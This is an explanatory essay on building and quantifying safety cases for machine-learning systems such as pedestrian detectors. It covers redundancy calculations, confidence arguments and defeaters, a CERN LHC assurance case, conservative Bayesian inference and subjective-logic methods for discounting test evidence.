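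A fitted tail can be wrong. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), a model built on sensor data from Waymo's automated cars predicted too many severe near-misses and too few mild ones, which is at least a cautious error. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) uses several criteria to choose the threshold and gives estimates, with confidence intervals, from Volvo field data.

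A more basic difficulty for the pedestrian detector is that the car measures near-misses with its own sensors. If the car fails to detect a road worker in reflective strips who steps clear just in time, it may record an uneventful drive. The near-miss data would then lack the events that lead to collisions. Åsljung acknowledges that the effect of sensor errors still needs investigation, and that his early results cover only human drivers and rear-end collisions.

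### Testing the parts of a redundant system

Another way to reduce the amount of test data needed is to build the system from several sensors, test each one and calculate how often they will fail together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of a car with a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, which brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. An error in one sensor therefore can't by itself make the car miss a pedestrian or brake when none is there.

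In 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, the sensors miss zero, one and two people respectively. A sensor that has never failed may still fail some day, so the calculation adds one miss and two encounters to each record. This is the same allowance that Littlewood and Strigini made for past projects. The estimated failure probabilities are then:

p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002, p₃ = 3/1,002

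The system misses a pedestrian if two or more sensors do. If the sensors fail independently, the probability is:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

That is about one miss in 91,000 encounters, estimated from a sample of 1,000. A team that tested the whole system as a black box would need roughly 100,000 encounters without a miss to reach the same estimate, so the design reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100. BMW's engineers and their co-authors chose the numbers for clarity rather than realism, and they present independence as a first assumption that needs further analysis.

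This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that once in 10,000 encounters something defeats two sensors at once, such as heavy spray or a person stepping out from behind a van. The system would then fail about ten times as often as the calculation predicts, yet a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such event. To show from data alone, with 95% confidence, that shared failures are rarer than 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, the team would need about 270,000 encounters. Unless the team has some other reason to believe the failures are independent, the saving in test data disappears. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) also finds that correlated failures reduce the saving, and considers how much data it takes to prove that the correlation is low enough.

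Different physical principles are one such reason, since darkness affects a camera much more than a radar. But this is an argument about design, and the 27 program versions that failed together show why it shouldn't be trusted too far. Having two sensors isn't enough either. SMIRK requires both the radar and the camera to report danger, so either one can cause a miss.

### Weighting tests by what the car will meet

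A team can also choose its tests freely and correct for the choice afterwards. It divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates how often the network fails in each, and weights each estimate by how often inputs from that cell occur in service. Those frequencies make up the operational profile. In the earlier example, the team could test as many dusk images as day images, to measure the dusk failure rate precisely, and still get the correct overall failure rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

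Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed a model of this kind for networks that classify inputs. They estimate the operational profile from data collected in use. For each collected image, they estimate what share of many slightly altered versions the network gets wrong. The sum of these shares, weighted by the operational profile, is the probability of misclassifying the next random input. Their test cases included simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle.

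The method gets more information out of each image because nobody has to label the altered versions. Dong and colleagues rely on other researchers' finding that, in real image collections, images of different kinds of object differ more, pixel by pixel, than the small alterations used in such tests. Any slightly altered picture of a pedestrian should therefore still show a pedestrian. This assumption may fail for a distant figure who occupies only a few pixels.

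The estimate also assumes that the weights are correct. If one encounter in five happens at dusk, instead of one in ten, the detector's miss rate is 4.8%, even though every measurement within the cells was correct. Rare cells cause the most trouble, because a cell that never appears in the collected data may get little or no weight. Even a black-and-white image of 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so for real images the team has to decide which features matter and group inputs by a manageable number of them.

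The model also treats successive inputs as independent, but consecutive images from a car's camera are not. For emergency braking, it makes more sense to treat each encounter with a pedestrian as one input.

Simulation can supply far more tests than any of these methods, and engineers can concentrate those tests on dangerous situations. In subset simulation, they run random scenarios, keep those that came closest to a collision, generate variations of them and repeat. If each round keeps the closest tenth, six rounds reach events with a probability of one in a million. Åsljung used this method on a simulated cruise control that faced cars cutting in, and the estimates came fairly close to the true failure rate in the simulator. Applying such estimates to real roads requires evidence that the simulated traffic, sensors and pedestrians resemble the real ones.

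### What the numbers depend on

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for shortening road tests of emergency braking and found that all of them had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings. None could fully replace driving on real roads. This negative result is more credible because the supplier Continental, which funded the work and employs two of the paper's authors, would presumably save money if shorter tests were enough.

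More measurement can fill some of the gaps. For example, a team that doubts its labels can have other people relabel a random sample of 3,000. If they find no errors, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. But this holds only if the second group worked independently and could see what was in the scene. Both groups may miss a pedestrian hidden by darkness. Burton and Herd conclude that a team has to combine statistical evidence with qualitative arguments to close the gap between the estimated failure rate and the actual one.

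Many of those qualitative arguments are about the process the team used to gather and label its data. For example, Dong and colleagues' safety argument supports a failure probability, but its central claim is that the team carried out the estimation steps rigorously.

To interpret a measured miss rate, a reader needs to know how the team obtained it. That requires far fewer facts than the broad argument that a system is safe because its developers followed a standard, and a critic can check them one by one, so needing them doesn't restore that argument. Without those facts, even a flawless result may mean very little. Suppose a team builds 20 networks, all slightly too dangerous to use, and tests each on fresh images with a test that such a network passes only 5% of the time. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. A passing network's test report would look just like a safe network's,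 and the reader would need a record of the other 19 tests to see the problem.

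## How can process evidence and measured results support one argument?

Habli and colleagues propose that the main argument of the safety case be about the product, with a process argument attached to each item of product evidence. The team then decides how rigorous each activity must be based on how much the main argument depends on its result, instead of taking a list of methods from a standard.

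### The missile interlock

Their example is a long-range air-to-air missile whose software must not cause a premature launch. The required failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁸, far lower than testing before release could demonstrate.

The argument starts with the design. Two software components, called interlock handlers, guard against a premature launch, and the designers implement them differently so that one fault is unlikely to defeat both. This lowers the failure rate directly, so each handler can be less reliable than the pair. Habli and colleagues don't give a new figure for each handler because they consider a precise value problematic. Roughly, if the target applies to each demand and the handlers fail independently, each may fail with probability √(2 × 10⁻⁸), or about once in 7,000 demands, which is close to what testing can demonstrate. But the handlers must really be diverse, which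 is a separate claim in the argument and needs its own support. That claim should be examined closely because of the 27 program versions that failed together.

The next claim is that the first handler meets its safety requirement. The team has no further design measures that would make this handler fail less often, so it offers evidence from black-box testing, which compares outputs with requirements without looking at the code, and from a mathematical analysis of the states the handler can enter. This evidence gives people more reason to believe that the handler works, but doesn't change how often it fails. The claim about a failure rate has therefore become a claim about confidence, and the team has to argue that its confidence is high enough for the failure rate it needs. Habli and colleagues accept that this judgement is subjective, and want the developer and the assessor to make it openly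 and agree on it.

Process arguments then support each item of evidence. For the black-box tests, the team has to show not only independence and traceability but also that the testers were qualified and that the tests covered every defined safety requirement and ran on the final code and the real hardware. For the mathematical analysis, the team has to show other things, such as that the engineers were competent in the method and that their model matches the running software. A general certificate of good process would not establish each of these points separately.

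### Assurance claim points

In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues extended the idea in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* by dividing the safety case into two linked arguments. They had found that people writing a single argument tended to include anything that might be relevant to safety, which made the argument long and its gaps hard to see. An official inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan had criticised many of the same faults.

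In their scheme, the safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons to believe it. The two are linked at assurance claim points, shown as small black rectangles on the lines of the diagram. Each rectangle marks something the safety argument asserts without justifying. The table gives an example of each type for the pedestrian detector and for the insulin pump that Hawkins and colleagues use as an illustration.

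| What the safety argument asserts | Insulin pump | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Inference: the lower claims are enough to support the upper one | Reducing the risk from each credible hazard makes the pump safe enough | A low miss rate on single images makes the car brake in time |
| Context: the background information is right | The list of hazards is complete | The stated roads are the ones where people will drive |
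| Evidence: the cited result supports the claim | Tests of the finished pump match its design | The test images give the true miss rate |

Evidence has to be both trustworthy and appropriate to the claim it supports. An accurate record of daytime tests is trustworthy, but it is not appropriate for a claim about driving at night.

At each point, the team uses the confidence argument to give positive reasons for the assertion, list what it still doesn't know, and explain why those gaps are tolerable. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* adds similar points that link the design argument to separate arguments about how people operate the system.

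### The pedestrian detector's argument, rebuilt

The evidence that Borg and colleagues published for SMIRK can be rearranged in this way. The main argument would be short:

> The detector rarely misses a pedestrian close to the car on the stated roads. On images its developers had never used, it missed 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres, which is below the 7% limit.

The test result needs at least three process arguments, for labelling, data selection and test independence.

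The argument for labelling is strong. The simulator records which pixels belong to the pedestrian, and a script draws a box around them, so nobody can overlook a person in the background. The requirements allow the box to be at most 10% larger than necessary, and the team checked a sample by hand. It is less certain that the labels suit their purpose. The team counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the network's box and the labelled box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. In one image, the labelled box stretched far below a pedestrian's arm, probably to include a single visible pixel, so the ratio fell to 0.3. The test counted this as a false alarm, although the network had detected a real person.

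How the team calculated the miss rate also needs checking. The 3.2% is 2,927 misses divided by 92,592 images, but only 87,012 of those images contained a pedestrian. Dividing by the smaller number gives 3.4%. The difference is small here, but if half of the images had shown an empty road, the same method would have given half the true miss rate.

For data selection, the team required images of every type of pedestrian in the simulator's catalogue that could appear on the stated roads. It also compared the mix with statistics on pedestrians killed in Sweden. Children make up 12.5% of the data and 12% of the deaths, and adult women make up 37.5% of the data and 31% of the deaths. These percentages describe the whole collection, but the training data included only three simulated pedestrians, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. It had no children or construction workers. Keeping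 the other pedestrians for testing was sensible, because it showed how the system copes with people it has not seen. But a process argument about the training data would have exposed the gap before the tests did, when the check for unfamiliar images rejected so many images of the construction worker.

The testers and the images were independent of development, but the standard for passing was not. The final verification used the same reasoning as the developers' internal tests, including the limit on repeated misses that did not match the written requirement. Testers who had taken their limits directly from the requirements would probably have noticed the mismatch.

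All three arguments help readers decide how far to trust the 3.2% figure. None of them supports concluding from that figure that the car is safe, because safety also depends on the car's speed, its brakes and how misses cluster in successive images.

### Where the questions stop

Confidence arguments seem to have no natural end. If a team trusts its labels because someone checked a sample, a reader can ask why that person should be trusted, and then question the answer. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that a team could collect evidence forever. They suggest weighing each gap in the evidence by how likely it is to hide problems and by how much of the safety argument would fail if it did. The effort spent on closing the gap should reflect that risk.

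For example, the team can leave open the possibility that a word processor corrupted the insulin pump's design document. Nobody has reported such a defect in the word processor, and tests of the finished pump would probably reveal a serious error in the document.

The same reasoning applies to SMIRK's gaps. A badly drawn box matters little to the final judgement, because the tests of the whole system check whether the car brakes and don't use the boxes. The simulator matters much more because it produced the training images, the labels, the network's test images and the system tests. One unrealistic feature could make all of them misleading. Hawkins and colleagues recommend looking for such shared weaknesses, since lines of evidence that have the same flaw can appear to confirm one another.

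This answers the objection in practice, though not in principle. The questions stop when someone decides the remaining doubt is small enough, and that person may be wrong. But the decision is on record, and an assessor can challenge it.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

People who write a safety case are trying to show that a system is safe, so confirmation bias may lead them to interpret ambiguous results in its favour. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson suggested in 2011 that safety cases might do harm even if they cost nothing, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider confirmation bias one of the credible objections. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, who support safety cases, concede in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) that the human judgement behind a traditional case is prone to this bias.

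Their remedy is to make authors look for defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt some part of the argument. A rebutting defeater attacks a claim, for instance by objecting that a detector said to recognise people at night does not do so when they wear reflective strips. An undermining defeater attacks evidence, for instance by pointing out that the labels may be wrong. An undercutting defeater attacks an inference, for instance by pointing out that even an accurate miss rate for single images might not show that the car will detect a person in time. Safety engineers have always asked such questions, but according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) they often leave them implicit. The 2021 edition of Goal Structuring Notation has a "dialectic" extension that lets a critic draw an objection in the diagram next to the part it attacks.

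Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, make this search a central part of the safety case. They want each step to be deductive wherever possible, so that the upper claim must be true if the lower ones are. An argument that deals with each hazard in turn is deductive only with an extra claim that the list of hazards is complete, and that claim needs evidence too. Nobody can fully support that claim for a detector on a busy street. Making the step deductive doesn't remove the doubt, but it ties the doubt to an explicit claim that readers can question.

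They also require evidence to distinguish between a claim and its opposite. One measure of its weight, for evidence e and claim c, is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim.

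Suppose that 95% of safe detectors and 80% of unsafe ones would pass an audit of their developers' process. The audit's weight is 0.15/1.75, or about 0.09. A test that 95% of safe detectors and only 5% of unsafe ones would pass has a weight of 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against using numbers here, because rough labels such as "high" and "low" are enough to make people ask whether an unsafe system would have produced the same evidence. In their own example, a team validated its method of judging test results on an earlier version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, that validation may have no value as evidence.

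The search can extend to a whole countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under Assurance 2.0 a case is incomplete until the team has refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. This rule would have helped with SMIRK, because "unless the test report used a different limit from the requirement" is an easy defeater to write, and comparing the two documents would have shown that it was true.

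A biased author can still raise weak doubts and dismiss them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, including where it came from, who reviewed it, what expertise they had and what risk remains. An assessor could then see whether the people who wrote a claim were also the only ones who questioned it.

### A safety case for the Large Hadron Collider

Millet, Diemert and colleagues point out that most published arguments are small demonstrations that rely on generic claims such as "All hazards have been identified". A larger public example covers the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, from its own beams, each of which carries as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. The Canadian company Critical Systems Labs and university researchers wrote this argument from public documents after the accelerator had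 been running for years.

Joyce, Millet and colleagues (2023) organised *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument* by how the design controls risk, not by compliance with a standard. They object that people can write a process argument with little or no understanding of the design. CERN's engineers also had no published guidance specific to a machine like the LHC. The top claim is that the system protects against damage from lost beam particles. Below it are separate claims for four subsystems: monitors that detect lost particles, an interlock that passes on the order to stop, a dump that steers the beam into a graphite block, and a system that supplies safe operating values.

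An argument with this structure has to address physical facts. The protection system must remove the beam within 400 microseconds of a failure. The monitors have 80 microseconds to report a loss, the interlock can take up to 120, and the dump can take 178. Together they need 378 microseconds in the worst case, which leaves a margin of 22. One defeater is that damage to a signal loop could prevent the interlock from passing on the order to dump the beam. The system addresses this by allowing the beam to circulate only while the loop carries a signal, so a broken loop triggers a dump.

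Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, report that the argument has 506 elements, including 105 defeaters, and took about 92 working days. They call this negligible compared with the ten years and roughly 200 million dollars that the protection system took to build. Whether the work was worthwhile depends more on what the team found than on how little effort it took.

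The team identified ten relevant doubts, or defeaters, that the documents it used did not explain in detail, and CERN's experts confirmed them. Joyce and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise revealed gaps in the public documentation but no previously unknown vulnerabilities. Viger and colleagues calculate that the team found 102 of the 108 relevant defeaters (94%). But the 108 include only those that the team or three CERN reviewers thought of, so the percentage does not account for any danger they all overlooked.

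The links the team found between subsystems are better evidence that the method is useful. For example, the dump's absorbers can take the heat of a normal beam, but perhaps not of an abnormally dense one, and the dump cannot control the beam's density. Another engineer's part of the argument addressed that doubt by describing how the beam is monitored. The team found six such links, all in places where somebody had written down a defeater, and CERN's experts were particularly interested in them. A checklist for each subsystem could easily have missed these links.

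Even this product argument depends on process, because most of its evidence consists of references to CERN's documents. A sceptical reader would still want to know how the engineers produced and checked those documents.

Language models may make it easier to search for defeaters. Viger and colleagues cite related work in which the models' suggestions led engineers to consider a wider range of doubts. They argue that an invented doubt is less dangerous than invented evidence, which can create false confidence. The suggestions still need review. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 of them, for the CERN case and for a car's cruise control. One is an objection to "total reliance" on the beam-loss monitors. It seems to overlook the interlock's roughly 200 connections to other systems, any of which can stop the beam if it enters an unsafe state.

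### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nobody has good evidence that safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found that the main study of the question relied on published literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. They considered accounts of successful projects little more than detailed anecdotes. Engineers could also spend the time a safety case takes on something else, such as more testing or a stricter standard for their industry.

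They reply that most other safety activities lack such evidence too, because serious accidents are rare and no two projects are alike. This fairly answers the charge that safety cases are uniquely unproven, but it is not a reason to prefer them. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) accepts that many safety cases are paperwork written after the design is finished, and argues that a better process for writing them would help more than new notations or tools.

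Habli, Alexander and Hawkins outline a study that could help settle the question. It would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the usual documents for DO-178C. Researchers would assess how well the engineers understood the software's contribution to hazards, then count the safety events it caused over five years of operation. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for familiar software, such as wheel brakes on a piloted airliner, but reduces safety events for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. If that is right, safety cases should be most useful for systems like the pedestrian detector. Habli and his colleagues doubt that any company would pay to do the same safety work several times, so they expect case studies of real projects to be more practical than experiments.

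Such studies might also show how safety cases help, if they do. For example, writing the argument may help engineers understand their system better. If so, a company that had software write its safety cases could lose most of the benefit, even if the finished documents looked the same.

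## Can confidence gained from a good process be expressed as a number?

In the missile example, the developer and the assessor had to agree that their confidence was high enough for the required failure probability, but they had no way to calculate that confidence. Researchers have tried to calculate it in two ways. Some form a prior belief from the quality of the process, then use test results to strengthen or weaken it. Others start with the test results and discount them for doubts about how the team produced them.

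A claim may contain two numbers, a failure rate and someone's confidence in it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines", where three nines means a success rate of 99.9%.

### Process as a prior belief

Developers who follow a strict process try to remove every dangerous fault, rather than aim for a particular failure rate such as 10⁻⁴. A natural way to express confidence in their work is therefore the probability that they succeeded. This is called the probability of perfection, where a perfect program is one that will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. Littlewood, Rushby, Bishop, Strigini and others developed the idea for conventional systems such as nuclear reactor protection. It avoids inferring a failure rate from a list of methods, which Bishop had criticised.

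Bayes' theorem can combine this probability with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every failure rate the system might have. Few assessors could justify one. Choosing one for convenience adds unsupported assumptions, which can determine the result when a test produces no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with them.

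Take the emergency shutdown function of a plant. Suppose its development gives the assessor a probability θ that it never fails. If it isn't perfect, it fails with some unknown probability q on each demand. The team runs n demands and sees no failure. A perfect system was certain to pass this test, and an imperfect one had a chance of (1 − q)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a failure on the next demand is:

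(1 − θ) q (1 − q)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The assessor doesn't know q, so she looks for the value that makes this expression largest. A tiny q would hardly ever cause a failure, and a large q would almost certainly have shown itself in the test, so the worst value lies in between. Let x = nq, the number of failures to expect during the test. For large n, (1 − q)ⁿ is very nearly e^(−x), and the expression becomes:

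(1/n) · x / [1 + (θ/(1 − θ)) eˣ]

Setting its derivative to zero gives the worst x:

x − 1 = ((1 − θ)/θ) e^(−x)

Substituting that value into the expression gives a bound on the chance of failure, (x − 1)/n. The table shows the results after 3,000 demands without a failure.

| θ, the probability of perfection | Worst x | Least favourable failure rate | Bound on the chance that the next demand fails |
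|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.10 | 1 in 1,430 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1 in 2,350 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 1 in 2,890 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 1.004 | 1 in 2,990 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Someone who began with no opinion about the failure rate would put the chance of failure at 1/3,002, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. With θ at 0.9, the bound is 25 times lower than that, even though the assessor has assumed the worst about everything else. When θ is close to 1, the bound is roughly (1 − θ)/(en), which is Bishop's formula for a program expected to contain 1 − θ faults. Raising θ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore lowers the bound about as much as doing ten times as much testing.

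The worst case depends on the question, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior which is pessimistic for one question can be dangerously optimistic for another. Suppose the regulator wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴, and the assessor reuses the row for θ = 0.9. The least favourable rate for this question is just above 10⁻⁴, because a system with that rate would probably pass the test and still exceed the limit. At that rate, her confidence that the system is perfect is only 92%. The row's rate of 1 in 2,890 gives 96%, so using it would make the evidence seem sufficient.

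### When failure is certain

For a learned model, θ in this sense is practically zero. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six data sets, which found persistent errors. SMIRK's network missed pedestrians even in its few simulated scenes. A single such miss refutes the claim of perfection and so removes everything the process contributed to the calculation.

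Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with a weaker belief about X, the car's probability of a fatal accident per mile:

P(X ≤ ε) = θ and P(X ≥ p_l) = 1

Here ε is the engineers' goal, and θ is the assessor's confidence, before any driving on public roads, that they reached it. The floor p_l is the best rate any car could achieve. It is above zero because a tyre can burst on a motorway even if the software is flawless.

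Suppose the assessor wants confidence c that X is no higher than some limit p, and that the cars drive n miles without a fatal accident. In the worst case, a car that met the goal only just met it, and a car that missed the goal has a rate just above p. Bayes' theorem then gives the distance required:

n = ln[(c/(1 − c)) · ((1 − θ)/θ)] / (p − ε)

Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Zhao and colleagues take that rate as the limit and set the goal at a hundredth of it. Without any prior belief, the standard calculation requires 275 million miles for 95% confidence. A prior belief of θ = 0.9 reduces this to 69 million, while a sceptic's θ = 0.1 raises it to 476 million. At θ = 0.5, the requirement is 273 million miles, almost the same as with no prior belief.

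At θ = 0.95 the formula gives zero, so a company that has already persuaded its assessor to be 95% sure of the goal doesn't have to drive at all to show with 95% confidence that its cars match human drivers. This is mathematically correct, but it means the method is only as reliable as the argument for θ. The method also can't support a limit stricter than ε, however much the cars drive, because the assessor expressed no belief about rates below the goal.

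The prior stops helping after a fatal accident. With θ = 0.9, the method then requires 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, while a Bayesian who starts by treating all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion. The pessimistic assessor allows for the possibility that a good car's rate is close to the floor, where a fatal accident is almost impossible. One accident is therefore strong evidence that the car isn't good, and her confidence could never recover if the floor were zero.

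Salako and Muhammad found a related problem with how testers record failures. Suppose an assessor of the pedestrian detector is 90% confident that misses and ghost braking together are extremely rare, and has set a floor only for the two combined. This is consistent with believing that a good detector never brakes for ghosts and that all its rare failures are misses. A single ghost braking then rules out the good detector, and the assessor's worst-case confidence falls permanently to zero. A colleague who knew that one failure had occurred, but not which type, could regain 95% confidence after enough driving, only because he knew less. Avoiding this problem requires justifying a separate floor for each type of failure, with evidence about each.

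### Process quality as a discount

Burton, Herd and their colleagues start from the measured result and ask how far to trust it. They use subjective logic, a calculus in which an opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, form an opinion from r observations that support the claim and s that count against it:

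belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

The 2 is a conventional weight for ignorance before there is any evidence. Uncertainty is 1 with no observations and shrinks as they accumulate. To get a single estimate, the team adds half of the uncertainty to the belief. Each opinion also corresponds to a probability distribution, from which the team can read an interval.

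The team then forms a second opinion, about whether the first is trustworthy, and uses it to discount the first. If t is the belief that the test data can be trusted, the team multiplies both the belief and the disbelief in the first opinion by t, and the remainder becomes uncertainty. Doubt about the data therefore weakens the evidence that the network is good without counting as evidence that it is bad.

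*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) combines such opinions to judge how confidently a team can say that a network meets a numerical safety requirement. Suppose the pedestrian detector must have a recall of at least 98%, meaning that it detects at least 98% of real pedestrians. The network finds the pedestrian in 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a recall of 99.5%. Somebody checks 1,000 labels and finds 997 correct. The supplier of the test data states that the data are 99.5% representative of the roads. The table applies Herd and Burton's discount one step at a time.

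| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimated recall | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Labels | 0.98999 | 0.00497 | 0.00504 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Representativeness | 0.98504 | 0.00495 | 0.01001 | 99.00% | 97.2% |

The estimate stays above the target, but the lower end of the interval falls below it, so the team can't claim with 95% confidence that the network meets the target.

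The last row has as much uncertainty as 198 tests with perfect data. Running 40 million tests instead of 40,000 would raise that number only to 199. It makes sense that more images can't make up for doubtful labels, which a team looking only at the size of its test set would overlook. But the discount for doubtful labels seems too large. If 0.3% of the labels are wrong, they can hide a miss in at most 0.3% of the tests, whereas the calculus treats the same figure as a small chance that the tests reveal nothing at all.

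The supplier's 99.5% also differs in kind from the other two figures, because the calculation includes no count to support it. If the team had only 90% belief in the supplier's word, a further discount would lower the estimated recall to 94.1%. A judgement about the supplier's honesty and competence would then affect the estimate more than 40,000 tests.

Herd and Burton tried the method on a network that classifies German traffic signs. It recognised 470 of 480 images of construction signs, or 98%. After allowing for the small sample and for how well the network's certainty scores matched its accuracy, they advise assuming no more than 94%. They then varied the share of combinations of weather, light and road condition that they assumed the data covered. When they assumed 90% coverage, the interval ran from 70% to 100%. They acknowledge that only further empirical work can show how well these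 intervals capture the real statistical uncertainty.

A second rule also covers the case where an assumption is false. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, combine three opinions: that the assumptions hold, that the system is safe if they do, and that it is safe even if they don't. With plain probabilities, this is the law of total probability. Suppose the team is 95% sure that the camera is working within its limits. If it is, the detector succeeds 99% of the time. If it isn't, a monitor safely switches the detector off 60% of the time. The overall figure is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 97%. With this rule the team can count the benefit of a backup, which it can't do with the discount. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes revising such opinions while the system is in use.

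### Adding up the errors instead

The team can also estimate how much harm each weakness in the evidence could do and subtract that from the permitted failure rate. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that recognises stop signs on German roads. The network may miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and this must be shown with 99.99% confidence. In a test on 100,000 flawless images of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149.

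Kläs and colleagues then remove the convenient assumptions one at a time. The network may be used outside its intended scope, because a car crosses into France or because Germany redesigns its signs. Nobody can test it on everything outside that scope, so they assume that it always fails there. They also assume that every wrong label conceals a miss. Warnings during operation help the team. In the example, a monitor catches 85 of about 200 misses in testing, which supports a claim that it catches at least 30% of them in operation. The table gives the miss rate that the tests must rule out after each step.

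| Added to the argument | Highest miss rate allowed |
|---|---|
| Tests on flawless data | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of uses are outside the intended scope | 0.15% |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| A satellite position check catches about half of the out-of-scope uses | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of labels are wrong | 0.15% |

Even a small share of wrong labels makes the test much harder to pass. If the team relied on testing alone and 0.1% of its labels were wrong, the network would have to miss fewer than 64 signs in the test, rather than fewer than 149.

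The same method gives a slightly lower estimate for the recall example than subjective logic did. The network misses 0.5% of pedestrians, wrong labels might hide another 0.3%, and the network might fail in all of the 0.5% of situations that the data don't represent. These add up to 1.3%, leaving a recall of 98.7% before any allowance for sampling error. This calculation is easier to defend because each figure has a plain meaning and a critic can check the worst-case assumption behind it.

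The calculation takes very little account of process, though. Kläs and colleagues consider careful construction and analysis necessary for reaching the target, but not evidence that the team has reached it. That work supports a separate branch of the safety case, which argues that the team reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable. Labelling quality enters the calculation only because someone can estimate how many labels are wrong.

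Some of the figures still depend on judgement. Kläs and colleagues accept that a team can rarely estimate out-of-scope use from statistics alone and will need experts, who should err on the pessimistic side. They also advise against giving numerical credit to checks that reject unfamiliar images, such as the one in SMIRK, because nobody has a representative sample to test them on. They still recommend using these checks as a last line of defence.

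### Can the arithmetic mislead?

Subjective logic is one of several methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. Another is a Bayesian network, in which conditional probabilities link each claim to the claims and evidence beneath it. Herd and Burton describe one by Denney and colleagues, who graded each source of doubt on a five-step scale from very low to very high and gave each step a range of probabilities. Dempster–Shafer theory, from which subjective logic borrows, lets an assessor leave part of her belief uncommitted. Ayoub and colleagues used it to score both how sufficient and how insufficient an argument was, to guard against confirmation bias.

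Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, safety researchers at NASA, objected that such calculi can yield implausible results. A well-known puzzle by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh shows how this can happen with Dempster–Shafer theory. In a version adapted to the detector, two engineers investigate a missed pedestrian. One is 99% sure that the lens was to blame and 1% sure that it was the network. The other is 99% sure that it was the radar and 1% sure that it was the network. Combining their beliefs with Dempster's rule gives complete certainty that the network was to blame, although both engineers thought this very unlikely.

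Audun Jøsang, who developed subjective logic, responded to this kind of criticism by saying that people were applying the rule to the wrong situations. In his view, the rule combines constraints. If the engineers really have excluded the radar and the lens respectively, the network is the only possible cause left, and the answer is correct. Subjective logic provides other rules for other situations.

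This reply answers the puzzle, but it leaves the assessor to choose the rule. For discounting alone, Herd and Burton list four methods and choose one by reasoning about what each is meant to represent. Their reasons are sensible, but they have no record of past predictions to show that the chosen rule gives accurate answers. A company that disliked the result could look for a rule that gave a more favourable one, and the new calculation would look just as rigorous.

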